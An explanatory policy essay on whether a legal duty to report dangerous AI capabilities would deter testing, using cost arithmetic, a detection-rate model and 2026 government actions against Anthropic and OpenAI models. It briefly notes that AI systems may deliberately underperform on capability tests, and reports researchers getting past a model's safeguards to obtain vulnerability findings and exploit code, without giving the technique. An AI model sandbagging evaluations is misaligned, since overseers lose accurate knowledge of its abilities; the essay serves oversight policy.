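A developer can report a threshold crossing only after discovering it, usually by testing. If reporting is burdensome, a developer may prefer not to test. Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024 that a duty to disclose test results could deter rigorous testing. Neither California nor Congress has enacted a duty to report crossings, so nobody has yet seen whether that warning was right. In place of direct evidence, there is some simple arithmetic, a theoretical model of capability testing, and a record of what companies and officials have done about dangerous capabilities without such a duty.

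### Whether to test and whether to report

A company decides whether to test a new model for a dangerous capability and, if the model reaches the threshold in testing, whether to report it. The figures in the following example are invented.

A test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a crossing. Declaring a crossing costs the company $50 million in delayed sales, extra safeguards and legal fees. The expected cost of testing and reporting honestly is therefore $1 million + 0.3 × $50 million, or $16 million. The cost of not testing depends on the law. In the table, the fine for skipping a test is $40 million, and the regulator catches half of the companies that skip one. Legal protection for reports cuts the cost of declaring a crossing to $20 million.

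| What the law does | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires reports of known crossings only | $16 million | Nothing | Not testing |
| Adds legal protection for reports | $7 million | Nothing | Not testing |
| Adds a fine for skipping the test, without protection | $16 million | $20 million | Testing |
| Adds both | $7 million | $20 million | Testing |

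Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to the second row. It limits how officials can use a report, but it does not require anyone to run a test. Legal protection reduces the burden of testing, but testing is still more burdensome than doing nothing. The bill's phrase "reasonably believes" helps a little, because a developer with strong evidence from another source that its model had crossed the threshold could not avoid the duty to report by cancelling the test.

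A fine for skipping tests works worst on the models that most need testing. If a company thinks the chance of a crossing is 80% rather than 30%, and reports have no legal protection, testing costs it an expected $41 million, while skipping the test and risking the fine costs an expected $20 million. Skipping is cheaper for any company that puts the chance above 38%, or above 95% if reports are protected. Protection also reduces the share of test-skipping companies that the regulator must catch. To make testing cheaper at the original 30% chance, the regulator must catch more than 40% of them without protection, but only 17.5% with it.

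The company's second decision is whether to report a bad result. A company that cares only about money will report if declaring the crossing costs less than the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose the fine for hiding a crossing is $60 million and the regulator discovers half of all hidden crossings. The expected penalty is then $30 million, so the company would report the result if declaring it cost $20 million but not if it cost $50 million.

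Whether a company plans to report a crossing also affects whether it tests. A company that plans to hide any crossing it finds expects to pay $1 million + 0.3 × $30 million, or $10 million, for testing, which is less than the honest company's $16 million. If the law fined companies for skipping tests but gave their reports no protection, this company would run the test and keep quiet about the result. Officials might see that every company was testing and wrongly conclude that the law was working.

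Companies already have reasons to test, which the example leaves out. A developer wants to find a dangerous ability before its customers do, and may face lawsuits or lose business if it doesn't. In California, large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that skips a test it promised may be breaking the law. But each company writes its own framework, so it can protect itself by promising less.

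### How long a crossing can go undetected

Even a company that tests in good faith can miss a crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model to show how this happens. It rests on four assumptions:

- Testers can rank dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity.
- At each level of the scale, the tests have a certain sensitivity, which is the rate at which they detect that an AI system has reached that level.
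- Testers estimate how dangerous the system is from the highest level that any test detects.
- Tests never give false alarms, so a test for a level that the system has not reached always comes back negative.

Under these assumptions, tests can miss an ability but never give a false positive, so the estimate is a lower bound and is too low on average. Bova and colleagues call the average shortfall "bias". If the tests have the same sensitivity, *k*, at every level, the bias settles at about 1/*k* as systems improve.

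Low sensitivity also delays detection. When a system is *d* units past a threshold, the chance that tests with sensitivity *k* have not yet detected the crossing is e^(−*kd*). With a sensitivity of 0.5, that chance is 61% at one unit past the threshold and 37% at two. With a sensitivity of 2, it is 14% and 2%. If sensitivity varies along the scale, testers replace *kd* with the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level.

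Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5 and systems that advance one unit per period. The table gives results for strong tests, with a sensitivity of 2, and weak tests, with a sensitivity of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured from real tests.

| Where the tests work | Chance of never detecting the crossing: strong tests | Weak tests | Average delay when detected: strong tests | Weak tests |
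|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every level | Close to zero | Just under 10% | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Up to level 6, with very little testing above it | About 10% | 40% | Just under 0.5 periods | 1.27 periods |
| As in the row above, but with a threshold higher than level 6 | Over 80% | Over 80% | About 1 period | About 1 period |

The average delay for weak tests falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27 when testing above level 6 nearly stops, even though the tests have got worse. This happens because the average includes only crossings that testers detect, and they now miss the ones they would have found late. A regulator who judged companies by how quickly they found the crossings they reported could reward the companies that missed the most.

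Putting all the effort into tests for severe dangers doesn't solve the problem either. When Bova and colleagues swapped the sensitivities, so that testers did little below level 6 and much more above it, the average delay grew by about one period. The testers also badly underestimated systems approaching the threshold, so a crossing could surprise everyone.

The reporting clock starts only when somebody detects the crossing, so weak tests delay the report. If one period is six months (an invented figure), weak tests would find a crossing nine months late on average, and strong tests three months late. Better tests would therefore shorten the delay by six months, while cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would shorten it by 12 days. Legislators have argued much more about deadlines than about the quality of the tests.

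Because tests will usually detect the crossing late, a reporting level set six months of progress below the danger point will not give officials six months to prepare. On the same invented figures, a company with strong tests would need a level nine months below the danger point, and a company with weak tests would need one 15 months below it. It would also need tests that are sensitive on both sides of that level.

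A fixed list of tests becomes less useful over time. In the theoretical model, old results carry over to new systems, so repeating the same tests adds nothing, and only tests at levels the previous system had not reached can reveal something new. A law that required particular tests by name could leave companies repeating tests that their models had passed years before.

Real tests are messier than the theory assumes. Biological and cyber abilities do not sit on one scale, and false alarms occur, so a company would sometimes report a crossing that had not happened. AI systems may also deliberately underperform, a more worrying possibility that Bova and colleagues list but do not model in detail. The theory also does not account for how test conditions limit results. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported on 26 June that Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some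 of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI concluded that the model was below Critical. In July, Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The June tests covered browsers, but the attack involved other software. A more capable model also took part, so the attack does not prove the June conclusion wrong.

### What a capability finding can cost

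The example above used an invented figure of $50 million for the cost of declaring a crossing. Events in June 2026 better illustrate what can happen to a company when the US government becomes worried about a model's capabilities.

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

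All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A developer that would rather not know whether its model is covered does not have to ask. On paper, the order therefore resembles the first row of the table of costs, in which a developer loses nothing by not knowing. But officials run the benchmark themselves, so a developer that takes part cannot design an easy test or adjust the threshold afterwards.

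That independence comes with secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the public will not learn where the threshold lies, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Some developers may not know either, if their staff lack security clearance. A secret benchmark makes it harder for a company to train a model to score just below the threshold, but also harder to predict the consequences of a test result. A cautious company may assume the worst.

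Ten days later, the government took a much more forceful step, using different powers. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

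Accounts of the government's reasons differ. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) relays a report by Bloomberg, which saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to that report, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and cited export-control laws on technology that foreign military intelligence could use, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), a Reuters account, gives his reason as the risk of military intelligence use by China, Russia or other countries of concern. The two accounts are compatible if the letter named a general danger without giving evidence about these particular models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern.

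The immediate cause appears to have been a weakness in the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the report revealed nothing about Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. However, this is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company had a strong incentive to play the finding down.

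The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the suspension began. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

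The process was hard for companies to plan for. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global reported. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent". It also thought that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government's finding of risk a factual basis in the public record. A company that reads this analysis could conclude that publishing evidence of its model's dangers would give the government grounds to restrict the model.

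OpenAI's experience that month was milder. Before the launch on 26 June, it showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, along with their capabilities. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices and was the first time the US government had tried to limit a frontier model before its public release. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, Sam Altman wrote that he had no objection to safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

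These events show that officials worried about a model's capabilities can get a product taken off the market within hours or delay its launch by weeks. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could remain a concern during the sale. The events do not show what happens to a company that declares a first crossing, because neither company had declared that its model had crossed a top threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's trouble began with somebody else's report about its safeguards, and OpenAI had concluded that Sol was not at Critical.

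There is also evidence that fear of such costs does not always stop companies from disclosing concerns. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in August, only weeks after it had been through the June restrictions. But one case cannot establish how the industry will behave, particularly as OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack.

### Pressures against reporting

Weak testing is well documented. Examples include Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 and OpenAI's tests for long-range autonomy in 2026. But both companies disclosed these weaknesses themselves, and neither case shows that anyone weakened a test on purpose.

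Bova and colleagues predict that competition will weaken the harder tests for more severe dangers, because companies that gain by releasing first will put most of their resources into getting new systems out. They also describe "motivated reasoning", in which staff facing a deadline dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal. Both are plausible, and a reporting duty could strengthen motivated reasoning, because the reporting deadline may never start to run if staff explain a result away before anyone "reasonably believes" it. Neither prediction has good public evidence in AI, and motivated reasoning would be hard for outsiders to detect.

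Companies can also avoid crossing a threshold by changing what counts as crossing it. Anthropic has rewritten its biological thresholds more than once, and OpenAI has published a disputed reading of its own framework, but the record doesn't make the reasons clear. A company trying to avoid crossings would presumably make its thresholds harder to reach every time. Anthropic's May 2026 change also made one easier to reach in one respect, which looks more like an attempt to describe the danger properly. A legal duty to report would make each rewrite more consequential, and a company that knew its next model was close to a threshold would have an obvious reason to revise the wording first.

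Developers can also avoid a report, less conspicuously, by measuring risk only after adding safeguards. Bova and colleagues list this among their barriers to good testing, because untested safeguards can make a dangerous system look safe. Google DeepMind's policy takes the same approach by promising to inform governments only when a risk is "unmitigated". It is unknown whether this policy has ever kept a government from learning that a model had crossed a threshold.

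The central prediction in this debate, that a reporting duty would make companies skip tests altogether, remains untested. The main developers do test and publish many of the results, but they currently choose the timing and wording. Their openness is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if each bad result triggered a legal deadline.

### Pressures towards reporting

Companies also face some pressures to declare a crossing too readily. Precautionary designations, such as those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, are the best documented example. If the safeguards are already in place, such a designation has few drawbacks for the company and protects it from accusations that it ignored a danger.

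Precautionary designation, in which a company treats a model as having reached a threshold before tests confirm it, is mostly good, but it could weaken testing under a reporting duty. A company might designate every new model this way, send a short notice and never run the expensive tests that would establish what the model can do. Officials would learn little beyond the name of the threshold. The rule should therefore allow immediate precautionary reports but require companies to submit test results within a set time, perhaps 60 days, and to explain any test they decided not to run.

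A dangerous capability can also be good publicity, because describing a model as too powerful to release freely can make it more attractive to buyers. The news site Machine Herald (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that in spring 2026 Altman dismissed Anthropic's restricted preview of an earlier model, Claude Mythos, as "fear-based marketing". Days later, OpenAI announced its own restricted-access cybersecurity model.

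The accusation is on record, but the alleged motive has not been established. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and his own company's decision suggests that restricted access has uses besides marketing. Restrictions also reduce sales. In the example above, if the publicity from declaring a crossing were worth $15 million, the net cost of declaring would fall from $50 million to $35 million, and the company would still rather not have crossed the threshold. A company would have reason to invent a crossing only if the publicity were worth more than the whole cost of declaring one.

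Confidential reports remove most of this temptation, because a company gets no publicity from a notice that only officials read. The company could still announce the crossing itself. Officials could then check the announcement against the test results, although a strict confidentiality rule might prevent them from correcting it in public.

### Required tests and outside evaluators

Given this arithmetic, a duty to report should probably come with a duty to test. The duty to test needs a trigger that a company cannot easily avoid, and the obvious choice is the amount of computation used in training. A second trigger should cover improvements made after training, such as better tools. Anthropic's former policy had triggers of both kinds and is a reasonable one to follow.

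Ensuring that tests are good is harder than requiring them, because a company could meet a bare requirement by spending an afternoon on an old question set. The law could require testers to remove refusal training, use the best available tools and record how much effort they made. It could also require them to state the highest level of danger their tests could detect. An official who receives a report of "no crossing found" should be able to judge from these details how thorough the search was because, in Bova and colleagues' terms, a negative result means very little if the sensitivity near the threshold was low.

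A technical agency would have to update these requirements often, since tests that are demanding now may be useless in two years. The government could instead do the testing itself, as in the June executive order's classified benchmark, but that order covers only cyber abilities, and companies can decline to take part. After its dispute with the government, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This goes further than its safety framework, which no longer includes a promise to notify the government when a model crosses a threshold. The commitment is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which models qualify.

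Outside evaluators may find abilities that the developer missed, and they make it harder for the developer to skip a test or hide its result. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government was acting on a technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Even if the technique was minor, as Anthropic says, the episode suggests that having several groups look for weaknesses is worthwhile.

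If evaluators raise the chance of discovery from 50% to 80%, the expected cost of skipping the test rises from $20 million to $32 million. The expected cost of hiding a crossing rises to $48 million, still slightly less than the $50 million cost of declaring one without legal protection. Better detection alone might therefore lead developers to run the tests but not report the results. The regulator would also need to raise the fine or lower the cost of reporting.

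An evaluator that a developer hires and pays also has a reason to keep the developer happy. This problem would be smaller if the government paid evaluators, if they were assigned at random, or if a firm could evaluate the same developer for only a limited number of years. Giving evaluators their own duty to report, as the FRONTIER Act does, would also help, provided the duty covers capabilities themselves and not only risks they judge unacceptable.

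### Protecting employees and prompt reports

Employees can reveal things that an evaluator never sees, such as a result that managers left out of the file or a decision to cancel a test. Hiding a crossing is riskier when someone might talk, and the risk grows with the number of people who know. But employees cannot disclose the result of a test that nobody ran. Whistleblower protection is therefore much more useful if testing is compulsory, because staff can then report a skipped test as a violation.

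Whistleblower protection would have to cover capability findings explicitly, because California's law may not protect an engineer who reports that a model has crossed a threshold if the company's safeguards seem to work. A simple rule would protect anyone who tells the responsible agency, in good faith, that a required test or report is missing, without requiring them to judge how dangerous the model is.

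Limiting penalties for those who report, as US aviation does, might make the company itself more willing to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a flight rule and reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, although it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA removes names from the reports before using them to study safety problems.

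The time limit is the feature most worth copying. If a law protects only prompt reports, a company that waits can lose that protection. In the running example, a company that reported within seven days would face costs of $20 million, while one that waited longer would face the full $50 million plus a possible fine. Moran's bill protects reports in general terms, and it could make the strongest protections depend on meeting the deadline. Anonymity, however, is hard to copy because there are only a few frontier developers and officials need to know which model has the capability.

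If a company promptly reports that its model has crossed a threshold but then releases the model without the safeguards it promised, the report should not protect the company from penalties for that release. The case for leniency is that reaching a threshold is not an offence, which does not excuse what the company does next.

Legal protection also would not have removed the main consequences that Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June, because neither was a fine. Moran's bill would still let agencies use a report to respond to a danger, and the government could have described the Fable 5 suspension as such a response. A law that barred officials from restricting a model because its developer had reported it would be hard to defend, since some reports will reveal models that somebody ought to stop.

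A better way to reduce this disincentive is to make the government's response more predictable. Anthropic argued for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company would benefit from such a process, but so would a regulator that wants candid reports. A developer is more likely to give early notice if it knows what evidence officials need before they can restrict a model, how long a restriction can last and how to challenge it.

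Agreed measures of severity would help officials decide which reports need an urgent response. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks that has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

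Such a scale rates safeguard failures rather than capabilities, although the first criterion is close to uplift. Because Anthropic's draft counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, that criterion would need a fixed baseline like the one in the company's biological thresholds. The companies also should not control the scale alone, since they would be helping to decide which of their own reports deserve attention.
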